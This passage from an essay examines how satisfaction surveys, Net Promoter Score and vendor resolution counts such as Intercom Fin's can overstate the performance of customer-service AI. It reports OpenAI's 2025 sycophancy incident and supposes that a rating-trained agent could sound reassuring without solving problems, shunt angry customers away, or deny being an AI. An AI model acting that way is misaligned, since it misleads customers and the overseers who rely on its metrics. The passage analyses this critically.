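These experiments used fairly simple bots. Language models can chat much more naturally, but that doesn't necessarily improve their ratings. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues showed 386 people a scripted conversation between a customer and an AI representative, with or without small talk. Average satisfaction was 4.91 with small talk and 5.79 without it, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. In a second experiment, set in online retail, small talk also lowered satisfaction, but by less (5.27 against 5.90). Participants found the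 small talk unexpected and awkward. In another experiment, people responded much better to small talk related to the purchase than to small talk on an unrelated subject.

Dharmaputri and colleagues did not test a human agent, but they cite earlier research in which such talk helped relations between people. If both findings hold, the same friendly remark could raise a person's rating and lower an AI's without changing the help that either gave. The participants read a conversation instead of seeking help with a problem of their own, so the effect could be smaller for a customer with a missing refund.

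#### Knowing that it is a machine

Customers penalize a machine only if they know or suspect they are talking to one. *Machines vs. Humans* (2019) reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. When customers were not told that the caller was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When they were told before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7% (the match with Samsung's 79.7% is a coincidence). These customers had shorter calls and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence was the same.

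The effect can be much smaller. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2025), an automated dispatcher called 11,000 truck drivers on a platform that matches drivers with loads. Telling the drivers at the start that the caller was a chatbot made them about 11% less likely to respond. Drivers have more reason to stay on the line for an offer of paid work than people have for a sales call, which may explain much of the difference. Still, a company that tested an AI without telling customers what it was can't assume that the result will hold once it tells them.

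Readers also can't assume that customers knew they were talking to an AI. *RealityTest* (2026) tests whether language models admit to being AI when someone asks. In one scenario, the model plays a customer service representative at a bank, with instructions that range from no mention of its identity to "Never say you are AI." A business could give its own AI the same instruction. Some customers would then think they were rating a person, and the score would include any goodwill they extend to people.

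Goodwill toward human agents may raise their ratings considerably. Many customers know or suspect that an agent's pay or job depends on the rating, and some will give five stars to a pleasant person who couldn't help them. They have no such reason to be kind to software. This would raise the staff's score relative to the AI's, while the AI's score would rise if its dissatisfied customers didn't answer the survey. These errors may cancel out, but readers can't tell if the company publishes only the two averages.

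### Following a biased score over time

A manager could accept all this and still argue that the survey is useful for tracking change. Even if 82% is not the true share of satisfied customers, a fall to 75% would be a warning, as long as the survey's error stayed the same.

This is a good argument if satisfied and dissatisfied customers each keep answering at the same rate. In the example above, the AI's satisfied customers answer twice as often as its dissatisfied ones. If the true share of satisfied customers falls from 70% to 60%, the published score falls from 82% to 75%. The published drop is smaller than the real one, but it is in the right direction, and a manager would be right to investigate.

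Now suppose that the true share of satisfied customers falls from 70% to 65%, and that the response rate among dissatisfied customers falls from 10% to 7%. The published score rises from 82% to 84% even though service got worse. The overall response rate drops only from 17% to about 15%, which few managers would notice.

The argument therefore works best over short periods in which the company asks the same survey question at the same moment and sends the same kinds of contacts to the AI. Week-to-week monitoring of a single system often meets these conditions. The argument is weakest when a company introduces AI, because that can change who contacts the company, which problems reach a person and who answers the survey, all in the same month. Klarna's statement that satisfaction held steady after its assistant's launch relies on this weaker kind of comparison. Slow changes can also distort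 ratings over longer periods. Gelbrich and colleagues found a smaller penalty for chatbots in more recent studies, possibly because the technology improved, people got used to it, or both. An AI's rating could therefore rise for years partly because customers mind it less.

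## Net Promoter Score and ratings that affect pay or reputation

Non-response bias can distort a satisfaction score, and so can people at the company who try to influence it because bonuses, jobs or share prices depend on it. Some of the best-documented examples of such influence involve the Net Promoter Score (NPS), which Fred Reichheld, a consultant at Bain & Company, introduced in 2003. A company asks customers how likely they are, on a scale from 0 to 10, to recommend it to a friend. Customers who answer 9 or 10 are "promoters", 7 or 8 "passives", and 6 or below "detractors". The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it can run from −100 to 100.

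*The simple metric that's taking over big business* (Colvin, 2020) describes how the Net Promoter Score spread. When Reichheld offered a single number, customer surveys could run to 100 questions, and managers needed long slide decks to explain the results. Bain let anyone use the score for free. By 2020 at least two-thirds of the 1,000 largest US companies used it, and an industry of consultants and survey-software firms had grown to help them.

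Because of the cut-offs, a customer whose answer improves from 0 to 6 doesn't change the score, but one who moves from 8 to 9 raises it. Subtracting one percentage from another also makes the result noisy. If 1,000 customers answer and the company has 50% promoters and 20% detractors, its score is 30, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The company would need about 5,200 answers in each year for a three-point rise from one year to the next to be statistically significant. When the electronics retailer Best Buy announced in 2019 that its chief executive was stepping aside, it listed a three-point rise among his accomplishments. Best Buy may well have had enough answers, but companies seldom publish how many they received.

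### Raising the score without improving the service

Suppose 40 of a company's 100 customers are promoters, 40 are passives and 20 are detractors. The table shows how the company's score could rise even if every customer got the same service as before.

| What happens | Promoters | Passives | Detractors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the survey and answers candidly | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
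| Staff persuade 20 passives to give a 9 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| The company doesn't survey 10 of the detractors | 40 | 40 | 10 | 33 |
| The survey arrives before 10 detractors discover their problem, and they answer as passives | 40 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Staff fill in 10 extra surveys with top marks | 50 | 40 | 20 | 27 |

Car dealers are the classic example of asking customers for top marks. Carmakers survey car buyers, usually with their own satisfaction score instead of NPS, and may base dealers' bonuses and their supply of popular models on the results. Drawing on 12 years of working in dealerships, Jones writes in *Why Car Salespeople Beg for Top Customer Survey Scores* that targets of 95% or more are common, and that a salesperson who misses the target can lose a bonus worth over a third of their total pay. Someone with six surveys at 95% and one at 90% averages about 94% and misses a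 95% target, so an 8 from a contented buyer can cost the salesperson the bonus.

Buyers have learned to exploit this by promising a 10 in return for a better price. Dealers sometimes avoid customers who might leave a bad score, which keeps those customers out of the satisfaction figures. A former sales manager told Jones about turning down sales to unhappy customers because it could take 15 perfect surveys to make up for one bad one. That is plausible, because with a 95% target, 15 perfect surveys are just enough to offset a single score of 20%.

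The survey may not be anonymous either. Consumerist's *Car Dealerships Still Don't Understand How Customer Surveys Should Work* (2015) quotes a Toyota customer whose salesperson phoned to scold them after they filled one in. Customers who expect such a call have a reason to give a high rating or skip the survey.

Subaru sued a California dealership in 2015, alleging that its employees had forged customer surveys, according to a trade report reposted by dealerELITE, a website for car dealers. Subaru alleged that employees entered false email addresses for customers so that they would receive the surveys themselves, and that they filled in 224 surveys in 2014, which earned the dealership bonuses it didn't deserve. Coe (2015), in *Subaru Says Calif. Dealership Forged Customer Surveys*, adds that the dealership had a history of poor evaluations. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and a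 lawyer who represents dealers said he would need to see much more evidence.

Some evidence suggests that pleading for good scores works less well than the anecdotes imply. MaritzCX, which runs surveys for carmakers, found that only 3% of consumers said a salesperson had influenced their answers. F&I and Showroom's *Dealers Lose When Influencing Satisfaction Surveys* (2004) reports a study of 97,000 buyers by J.D. Power, another survey firm, which concluded that coaching customers was neither widespread nor effective. Both firms depend on such surveys for their income, and people may not notice or admit that someone swayed them. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that every good score comes from pleading. They don't cover other methods, such as withholding surveys, because customers who never receive a survey can't report any pressure.

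Choosing whom to survey is probably the more serious problem, and it can skew results even when nobody intends it to. Colvin describes a car insurer that wanted feedback on its claims process but surveyed only customers whose claims it had paid, because those cases were finished. According to Contact Center Pipeline's *Survey Erosion*, contact-centre agents who offer the survey themselves tend not to offer it after a bad call, and some companies survey only customers whose cases they consider resolved. Some companies also start counting a 3 out of 5 as "satisfied". Samsung's share of satisfied customers, for example, would be 45% if only five stars counted and 79.7% if three or more did.

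A company can also raise its score by surveying people who have just placed an order and not those it is chasing for a late payment, or by colouring the 9 and 10 green and everything below 7 red. Reichheld told Colvin that a company can add 30 to 40 points by sending the survey under its own name instead of having someone else ask about several companies. In the comparison that accompanies Colvin's article, US department stores ranged from 29 to 42. Adding 30 points would put the lowest-scoring store well ahead of the highest-scoring one, so a company's own score can't be compared with a rival's unless the same people collected both in the same way.

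### What executives told investors

In 2019, Khadeeja Safdar and Inti Pacheco of the Wall Street Journal counted how often companies mentioned Net Promoter Score on quarterly earnings calls. Low (2019) reposted their article in *Why CEOs Are Embracing 'Net Promoter Score' As A Performance Metric*. The reporters started with more than 40,000 call transcripts from 2003 to 2018, covering 688 companies that had been in the S&P 500 at some point. They counted each paragraph that used the term as one mention and ignored analysts' questions. In 2018, 50 companies in the index made more than 150 mentions, over four times as many as five years earlier. No executive on any of the calls said the score had fallen.

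Scores do sometimes fall, but executives probably mention the score when it is good and talk about something else when it isn't, so investors would get a misleading picture even if every statement were true. If each of the 50 companies had told investors which way its score had moved, and each had only a one-in-ten chance of a fall, the probability that none would report a fall would be about 0.5%. The Journal left out 209 companies that others had since acquired, and some of those might have reported a fall, but their absence doesn't explain why none of the rest did.

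Executives may also have a personal interest in the score. It appeared in 56 proxy filings in 2018, the documents in which US companies tell shareholders about matters such as executive pay. American Express, Best Buy and Citigroup were among the companies that listed it as a criterion for executive pay. Reichheld called its use for bonuses "completely bogus" and told the Journal he had had no idea how people would manipulate the score for their own benefit.

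Investors might tolerate some of this if the score predicted growth, as Reichheld claimed in 2003. Timothy Keiningham, a marketing professor at St. John's University in New York, and his colleagues tested the claim in two studies published in 2007, using thousands of customer interviews. They found that the score was no better than other survey measures at tracking revenue or predicting what customers would do. MeasuringU, a firm that researches how people use products, notes that these studies, like Reichheld's original work, were weakened by having only a few companies in each industry. It interprets their results as showing that NPS is closely related to ordinary satisfaction scores and is sometimes the best predictor. In a separate review, MeasuringU notes that a 2015 study by de Haan and colleagues, which used the true 0-to-10 question and followed customers over time, found a small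 correlation with their later intentions.

Bain replied that companies' internal analyses are better than those of outsiders. Several companies told the Journal that their score was correlated with revenue growth, but none would disclose the data. The published evidence suggests that NPS is an ordinary satisfaction measure with an unusually noisy formula. It has some value, but the evidence doesn't justify treating a rise as a sign of future profit.

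### How ratings rise when bad ones hurt

Ratings can lose their meaning even when the people being rated don't manipulate them. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online labour market where employers hire people for remote work, such as programming or data entry, and then rate them. The share of workers who got a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Almost 82% of employers left feedback, so missing feedback is a much smaller problem here than at Samsung.

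The researchers wanted to know whether the work had improved or employers had become more generous. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the written comments, then applied it to later reviews. Comments became somewhat more positive over time, but star ratings rose much more. The researchers attribute over half of the increase in ratings to inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

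The platform had also begun asking employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor future employers would see. Private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. After ten months the platform started showing future employers each worker's average private rating, updated in batches so that workers couldn't tell who had given which score. Private ratings began to rise immediately, although the written comments hardly changed. Employers seem to have been reluctant to damage someone's prospects. Fear of an angry worker can't have been their main motive, since they were still effectively anonymous.

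That reluctance reinforces itself. Once most workers have five stars, a four is damaging, so fewer employers give one, which makes the next four more damaging. The car buyer who learns that an 8 counts as a failure has the same reason to avoid giving one.

Changing the rating question may limit inflation for a while. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018), also a study of an online labour market, tested new questions and found no noticeable inflation during the trial. Clients did become more generous as they gave more ratings, perhaps by a full point after 100, but scores should stay informative as long as new clients keep arriving. However, if a company reports its score to investors, a new question makes it hard to compare the score with earlier years.

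### Reichheld's accounting measure

Reichheld never accepted that the score itself was at fault. In *The Dubious Argument Against NPS*, his 2019 reply to the Journal, published by Bain & Company, he blamed companies that had made the score a goal and wrote that front-line pay should almost never depend on it. In 2021, he and his Bain colleagues Darci Darnell and Maureen Burns complained in Harvard Business Review's *Net Promoter 3.0* that companies publish scores without saying which customers they surveyed or how many answered, and without any safeguard against pleading, bribery and selective surveys. They concluded that NPS needed a companion measure based on audited revenue from all customers.

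WARC's *Beyond NPS* explains that earned growth has two parts. The first is this year's revenue from customers who were already customers last year, divided by last year's total revenue. The second is revenue from new customers who came through referrals rather than advertising, also divided by last year's total revenue. The earned growth rate is the sum of the two parts minus 100%.

Suppose a company had revenue of $100 million last year. This year its existing customers spent $85 million, new customers who came through recommendations spent $10 million, and new customers won by advertising spent $20 million. Revenue grew by 15%, but earned growth is 85% + 10% − 100%, or −5%. The overall growth rate hides the fact that the company lost more revenue from existing customers than it gained through recommendations.

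Nobody can raise the first part, revenue from existing customers, by asking customers for a 10, and an auditor can check it against the accounts. The second part is harder to check because accounts don't normally record why a new customer came. The company may have to ask them, which is again a kind of survey. Forrester's *Earned Growth* says in its subtitle that some companies can't implement the measure. Revenue from existing customers also rises with prices, and people may stay with a bank or energy supplier they dislike because switching is a nuisance.

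The bigger limitation of earned growth for judging an AI agent is that it describes the whole company. To compare AI with staff on this measure, a company would have to randomly assign customers to one or the other and track each group's spending over the following year. One refund chat probably has little effect on a year's spending, so the groups would have to be very large.

### When an AI does the work

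An AI agent earns no commission and can't lose its job, so it has no motive of its own to plead for top marks or to skip the survey after a bad chat. If that were the only change, replacing staff with AI would make ratings more accurate. It could also make the AI look worse than the staff it replaced. In the table above, staff who avoided surveying half of their detractors would score 33, while an AI that gave the same service but surveyed everyone would score 20.

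The company and the AI vendor still gain from a high score, though, and they control the software. They can survey only customers whose chats the system has marked as resolved, ask for a rating before the refund is due, or count a 3 as satisfied. They can also put a plea for a high score in the AI's closing message and, unlike a car dealer, test several versions on thousands of customers and keep the one that gets the highest ratings. Faking surveys seems less likely without individual bonuses, but a vendor whose contract depends on the score would face a similar temptation.

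Colvin notes that companies often attribute a rating to the last person the customer dealt with, so an AI could keep its average high by handing every angry customer over to someone else, much as the sales manager did by turning unhappy buyers away.

AI can also inflate ratings without anyone intending it, because a company can train the system on the ratings themselves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a faulty update to the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025. During one stage of training, the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within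 days.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user ratings had probably made the problem worse. The account shows how a company can miss such a problem, though not that ratings alone caused it. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests tracked flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

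ChatGPT is a general assistant, so the same thing may not happen in customer service, where a customer with a missing refund will eventually notice that flattery hasn't produced it. But the survey usually comes before that. A system trained on ratings could learn to offer a case number and a promise, which earned five stars from Hong and Potteiger's customer. Its score would rise as it got better at sounding reassuring, whether or not it solved more problems. Its managers might sincerely believe that the service had improved, whereas a pleading salesperson knows what he is doing.

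In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the problem, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A customer-service company could similarly train its AI on whether the refund arrived or the customer had to write again. But any measure used in training becomes weaker evidence of quality, because the AI may have learned to raise it in ways nobody wanted. A company that trains on one outcome should therefore report another that it has kept out of training.

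## Intercom's Fin and what counts as a resolved conversation

Ratings in training can reward an AI for sounding reassuring, and a price per solved problem can reward the company selling it for making it sound that way. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charges businesses for its AI agent Fin mainly for each conversation it counts as resolved. How it counts resolutions therefore determines both the success rate it advertises and the buyer's bill. The company now calls itself Fin too, and in June Salesforce (2026), a much larger software company, announced an agreement to buy it for about $3.6 billion.

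### When Fin earns 99 cents

Intercom explains what it counts as a resolution in a help article, Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. If a customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks", Intercom counts a confirmed resolution. If the customer leaves without asking for more help, it counts an assumed resolution. Either costs the buyer $0.99, and Intercom charges at most once per conversation. For buyers who run Fin on another company's help desk, Intercom specifies that 24 hours of silence after Fin's last answer counts as an assumed resolution. Those buyers pay at least $49 a month, which covers 50 resolutions.

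Intercom doesn't charge when Fin has only returned a greeting, when Fin detects frustration and hands the customer to a human, or when Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies. If a customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge.

Sher acknowledges that the buyer still pays 99 cents when a frustrated customer leaves. A stranger case is the customer who asks for a human, is first asked for more details, and then goes silent. Sher lists this as a billable resolution, but promises in the same article that Intercom never charges when a customer explicitly asks for a human "at any point".

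A reply from the buyer's own staff doesn't cancel the charge either. In bosbeest (2025), *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on Intercom's customer forum, the company admitted it had told buyers the opposite at an event two weeks earlier. If an employee corrected a wrong answer from Fin, the conversation would still count as resolved by Fin if the customer hadn't asked for more help.

According to Fin's *Resolution Rate*, the agent resolves an average of 76% of conversations across all its buyers. Around March 2026, Intercom gave the average as 67%. The rate includes only conversations in which Fin takes part, so a buyer can raise its rate by keeping hard questions away from Fin. Fin also offers a stricter measure, the automation rate, which multiplies the resolution rate by the share of conversations Fin joins. If Fin joins 60% of a buyer's conversations and resolves 76% of those,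 it resolves about 46% of all the buyer's conversations.

The published average doesn't show how many resolutions customers confirmed. Intercom could easily work this out, because each buyer's reports show the confirmed and assumed rates separately, according to Intercom's *Fin AI Agent report*.

Intercom's marketing defines a resolution more strictly than its billing does. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate*, a guide for buyers, warns that differences in definition can move a vendor's rate by 20 to 30 percentage points, and advises buyers to ask whether a vendor counts customers who simply stop responding. Intercom does count them, yet the guide claims that Fin counts only "genuine, positive resolutions". Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, also describes a much stricter rule than Intercom's current one. Its *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes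 a charge only when the customer confirms that the answer worked.

### Zendesk's second check

Zendesk, a rival that has charged by the resolution since August 2024, also accepts a customer's silence as a sign of resolution but adds an AI check. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* requires 72 hours of inactivity for standard chat agents, plus an AI evaluation confirming that the agent's response was relevant. In the advanced version, a language model evaluates the conversation to determine whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. By default this happens two hours after the customer's first message, though the buyer can extend the wait to 72 hours. A conversation transferred to a human doesn't count as a resolution.

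These details affect how the chat with the customer missing a refund is counted. She let her first chat time out and wrote again two days later. Fin would count an assumed resolution after 24 hours and reverse it only if she went back to the same conversation. Zendesk's standard agent would not yet have counted the chat as resolved when she returned. Its advanced agent, on the default setting, would have sent the chat to the language model within two hours, and the model would probably have judged it resolved. If she telephoned instead, neither company's rule would connect the call with the chat.

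Zendesk's check should catch plain failures, such as an answer to the wrong question, that Fin's rule would count as resolved if the customer left without replying. But like AWS's goal success rate, it uses only the conversation as evidence. Zendesk also earns more when its model is lenient about what counts as resolved.

### One hundred conversations

Suppose Fin takes part in 100 of the shop's conversations:

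- In 21, the customer thanks Fin for its answer.
- In 58, the customer leaves in silence after an answer.
- In 5, the customer leaves after Fin asks a clarifying question.
- In 16, Fin hands the customer to a human.

Within five days, 18 of the 58 silent customers come back with the same problem. Three return to the old conversation, and the other 15 start a new chat, send an email or call.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
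|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 100 − 16 | 84% |
| Resolution rate under Fin's rule | 21 + 58 − 3 | 76% |
| Resolution rate without any customer who came back | 21 + 58 − 18 | 61% |
| Confirmed rate | 21 | 21% |

These numbers are invented, and they may overstate the AI's performance. In the example, 23% of the apparently resolved customers come back within five days, whereas T-Tech's AI agent had a repeat-contact rate of 39.8% over the same period. At that rate, 31 of the 79 would return, and the third figure in the table would be 48%.

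It is still unclear whether Fin helped the 40 customers who left without comment and never came back. Fin solved 21 problems if it helped none of them and 61 if it helped them all, so the advertised 76% is too high even in the best case.

Fin may still save the buyer money. The 76 resolutions cost $75.24. Fin's guide for buyers gives $8 as an example of the cost of a conversation with a human. At that rate, the 16 handovers cost $128, and the 15 customers who return by another route cost $120 if they all reach staff. The total is about $323, compared with $800 if staff had handled all 100 conversations. A generous count of resolutions therefore hurts the shop's budget less than it hurts the customers wrongly recorded as helped, unless enough of them take their business elsewhere.

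### Satisfied or stuck

Customers often have no reason to reply to a good answer. Someone who asks about opening hours reads the answer and closes the chat, so the confirmed rate surely understates how often an AI resolves a conversation. Others leave without replying because they have given up, their train has arrived, or they plan to call later.

Buell, Campbell and Frei (2010), in *Are Self-Service Customers Satisfied or Stuck?*, studied a similar ambiguity in why customers stay with their bank. They counted how often each of 26,924 customers of a large US bank used tellers, telephone agents, cash machines, automated phone lines, online banking and online bill payment during 2003. They combined these counts with a satisfaction survey and checked a year later who still had an account.

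Customers who did more of their banking by self-service were about as satisfied as those who used tellers. In the 2009 conference version of the study, Buell and colleagues estimate that moving from no self-service to all self-service would lower satisfaction by 0.03 points on a five-point scale. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the confidence interval is narrow (roughly 0.07 lower to 0.01 higher), which is fair evidence that satisfaction was nearly equal.

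Yet heavy users of online banking and bill payment were more likely to stay than equally satisfied customers who used tellers. For a customer who did everything through online bill payment, the estimated difference was about 5 percentage points. Cash machines and automated phone lines had no such effect. The researchers suggest that loyal customers "may be stuck, not satisfied", because someone who has typed in all their bills would have to do it again at a new bank.

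The researchers inferred the trouble of switching from the loyalty that satisfaction couldn't explain, so other differences between customers may have contributed to their estimate. They also studied account closures, and closing an account is a much bigger decision than closing a chat window. But the reasoning carries over, because doing nothing is weak evidence of satisfaction when doing something is a nuisance. A silent departure is fairly good evidence that the answer worked if the shop has a clear button for reaching a person, but much worse evidence if the shop hides the button or has a 40-minute queue. Fin's rule gives the same credit in both cases.

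A 2012 dissertation, *The Long-Term Impact of Service Personnel Practices on Customer*, provides more direct evidence on silent customers. People who did not complain about a service failure thought considerably less of the company than people whose problem the company had fixed. Their opinions were only slightly better than those of customers who complained and were failed again.

### Who gains from a generous count

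Paying per resolution has advantages for the buyer. Intercom earns nothing when a customer asks for more help and gets a human, so it has a strong reason to make Fin better at answering questions. A vendor that charges for each conversation earns the same whether or not its AI solves the problem. Buyers can also look up every conversation they paid for, and Zendesk (2026) announced a similar list in May. A buyer who finds bad charges can complain, although Intercom's help article gives no procedure for disputing them.

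The weakness is in the cases between success and plain failure. Intercom earns 99 cents if Fin gives a vague but confident answer and the customer leaves, but nothing if Fin admits that it has no answer, or asks a question and the customer leaves. Intercom therefore has an incentive to make Fin answer rather than ask or admit ignorance, at least with customers who won't push back. It may well not act on this incentive, since buyers who notice bad answers can cancel, and Sher advises them to set rules that pass frustrated customers to staff sooner.

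Buyers have a reason to want a strict count because they pay for every resolution. But the manager who chose the vendor may also report the resolution rate to the board, and 76% looks better than 61%. Regulators have acted against companies for false claims about AI performance, but a buyer would struggle to argue that a counting rule published in the vendor's help pages is a false claim. The customer who contacts support has the clearest interest in a strict count but isn't a party to the contract.

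The buyer could check the resolution figure by contacting 200 randomly chosen customers whose silence counted as a resolution and asking whether their problems were solved. If they all answered, the survey would estimate the share whose problems were solved to within about 7 percentage points.

### Satisfaction scores without a survey

Vendors also offer satisfaction scores that AI infers from the conversation, like the one Hong and Potteiger tested. Level AI argues for such scores in *Why your CSAT dashboard is lying to you*, but it sells one and so has an interest in the result. The analysis covers about 9.4 million conversations from the first half of 2026. Customers answered a survey after 4.2% of them and gave an average of 4.36 out of 5, while the AI's average for all conversations was 3.73. Level AI concludes that surveys overstate satisfaction by 0.63 points.

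Its own table, which shows how many customers answered the survey at each level of the AI's score, suggests a more modest conclusion. From it we can work out that the AI gave the conversations with a survey answer an average of about 3.95. Only about 0.22 of the 0.63-point gap therefore comes from who answered. The other 0.41 comes from different ratings of the same conversations, which averaged 4.36 from customers and 3.95 from the AI.

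Level AI attributes that disagreement to customers inflating their scores. This may explain some of it, since people can be polite or feel pressured to give a good score. But satisfaction is the customer's own opinion, so a model that differs from it may be wrong. The two scores have a correlation of 0.39, weaker than the 0.65 that Hong and Potteiger reported, and they differ by an average of 1.07 points on a scale that spans only four.

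Level AI also emphasises that the gap is widest for the worst conversations. Where the AI gave a 1, customers gave 2.77 on average, and where it gave a 5, they gave 4.88. Random error in the AI's scores would alone produce some of this pattern, because the lowest-scored conversations would include many that the AI had marked too harshly, and their customers' ratings would be closer to the average.

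The analysis is better evidence on who answers the survey. Customers whose problem the AI classified as resolved answered 4.97% of the time, compared with 3.22% for those whose problem it classified as unresolved. This fits the Samsung study, although in both cases a model classified which customers were unhappy.

Unlike a survey, an inferred score covers every conversation, and staff can't improve it by not surveying angry customers. A company could also use the same model to score its AI and its human agents. But the comparison would be fair only if the model made the same errors for both, which is doubtful if it shares the bias toward fluent chats that Hong and Potteiger found. Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent with any helpdesk* lists a "CX Score", an AI rating of customers' conversations, in an add-on that starts at $99 a month. A buyer who relies on it would be using Intercom's software to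 check Intercom's agent, so asking the 200 silent customers would be a useful test of this score too.

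## A Taobao experiment in which ratings rose and repeat contacts did not fall

Asking silent customers whether their problem was solved takes effort, but a company with good records can also look at what customers did next. On Taobao, Alibaba asks customers to rate each service chat from one to five stars and records whether they come back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues used both measures to study a randomised test that Alibaba ran from 23 January to 19 February 2024.

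The AI in this test helped human agents rather than replacing them. Customers who needed help, for example with a refund or an exchange, first dealt with an older chatbot, and those it couldn't help could go on to an agent. The test covered 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job, and Alibaba randomly gave about half of them the AI assistant. The assistant showed the agent two lines of text, one naming the likely problem and one proposing a next step, such as speeding up an exchange. The agent could send a line with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

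The agents handled 2.56 million chats in the four weeks of the test and the four weeks before it. Customers rated about 15% of these chats, and they came back with the same problem after 38% of all the chats.

### Having the assistant and using it

Agents who had the assistant used its suggestions in only about 22% of their chats. About 18% never used them, and 6% used them in every chat. Ni and colleagues therefore report two effects.

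The effect of access is the average difference between all the agents who had the assistant, whether or not they used it, and all those who didn't have it. Alibaba assigned access at random, so the comparison is fair, and a manager can use it to see what happened when the company switched the tool on. But it is a poor guide to how much the tool helps in a chat where the agent uses it, because it averages over many chats where the agent didn't.

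Comparing chats with and without an AI suggestion would not answer that question either. Agents with lower ratings and less experience used the assistant more, so the tool would get the blame for their weaker chats. Instead, the researchers in effect divide the effect of access by the extra use that access caused:

effect of use = effect of access ÷ rise in usage caused by access

Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.042 points and usage by 22.8 percentage points, so the estimated effect of use is 0.042 ÷ 0.228, or 0.184 points. That is the gain for an agent who goes from never using the assistant to using it in every chat, which few agents did. A company that reported 0.184 points as the result of its rollout would overstate the gain more than fourfold.

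The division also assumes that the assistant affects customers only through the suggestions that agents send. This is doubtful because an agent who reads the diagnosis and then types a fresh reply counts as not having used the assistant. The researchers checked for an effect on the ratings of agents who had the assistant but never used it, and found no significant one. However, the estimate for these agents was +0.039 points, with a margin of error of about 0.06, and was almost the same as the 0.042 effect of access for all agents. The check is therefore too imprecise to rule out a benefit from reading the suggestions. If there was such a benefit, 0.184 is too high, but the 0.042 estimate is unaffected.

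### Small gains in ratings and none in returns

| Measure | Average | Effect of access | Effect of use in every chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | 7.9% shorter | 27.6% shorter |
| Length of chat | 466 seconds | 1.1% shorter | 4.1% shorter |
| Customer rating | 3.46 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings at one or two stars | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customers returning within three days | 38% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

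Access to the AI saved about three seconds in identifying the problem and about five seconds in a chat of nearly eight minutes. The average rating rose by about 0.04 points (95% confidence interval about 0.01 to 0.08), as if four in every hundred customers who gave a rating had added one star. These gains are statistically significant but small.

The estimated effect of zero on repeat contacts is more informative than most findings of "no significant difference" because the interval around it is narrow. About 380 of every 1,000 chats lead to a return, and access could plausibly have changed that number by only about four in either direction. For use in every chat, the range is wider, at about 18 in either direction.

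Access to the assistant didn't change the share of chats that customers rated. This makes it less likely that ratings rose only because different customers answered the survey, but it doesn't rule out non-response bias.

### Why a better rating need not mean a solved problem

Ni and colleagues think the ratings reflected a real improvement in how agents dealt with customers. Agents replied about 5.5% faster when they used the assistant, and customers wrote shorter messages, uploaded fewer photos and more often answered with just "okay". Customers have a better experience when they have to explain less, even if their refund takes just as long.

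The researchers attribute the unchanged returns to Alibaba's rules on what an agent may offer, which stayed the same. The assistant could help an agent find the right reply and word it well, but it couldn't authorise a refund the rules didn't allow. Over three-quarters of the assisted agents' chats were about refunds, so this explanation is plausible. It also means the result may not apply to an AI that has the authority to issue refunds itself.

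This result weakens the case for using ratings as evidence of solved problems. If Alibaba had reported only the ratings, readers would naturally have concluded that the assistant helped solve more problems, but the repeat contacts give no sign that it did. In the later Taobao experiment, where an AI handled chats itself, Wang and colleagues found that ratings on those chats fell substantially while repeat contacts again changed little. Ratings can therefore rise or fall without much change in repeat contacts.

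Repeat contacts are an imperfect measure too. Some customers come back only to ask how a refund is progressing, so 38% is not the share of problems left unsolved. Others never come back even though their problem wasn't solved, and the same may be true of the silent chats that Fin counts as resolved. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) calls such exits "silent abandonment", and *Some Customers Would Rather Leave Without Saying Goodbye* (Ascarza, Netzer and Hardie, 2018) describes a similar "silent" churn among people who ignore a company's messages instead of cancelling their accounts.

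Because some customers with unsolved problems don't return, the number of repeat contacts could stay the same even if the assistant changed how many problems agents solved. Suppose agents without the assistant solve 50 of 100 problems, and 38 of the other 50 customers (76%) return. Agents with the assistant might solve 52. If the friendlier chats also encouraged disappointed customers to try again, so that 79% of the remaining 48 returned, the company would again count 38 returns and miss the improvement. Agents with the assistant might instead solve only 48, while the reassuring tone persuaded more people to wait or give up. If 73% of the remaining 52 customers returned, the company would still count 38 returns and miss the harm.

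Either story needs two effects to cancel almost exactly, which would be quite a coincidence given how narrow the interval is. The simpler explanation is that the assistant solved about as many problems as agents did without it. But the second story is more worrying for other companies, because an AI that sounds reassuring could lower the repeat-contact rate without solving anything.

### The decline among the top-rated agents

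The averages also hide large differences between agents. Ni and colleagues sorted the agents into five equal groups by their average rating in the four weeks before the test. The estimates below are for access to the assistant.

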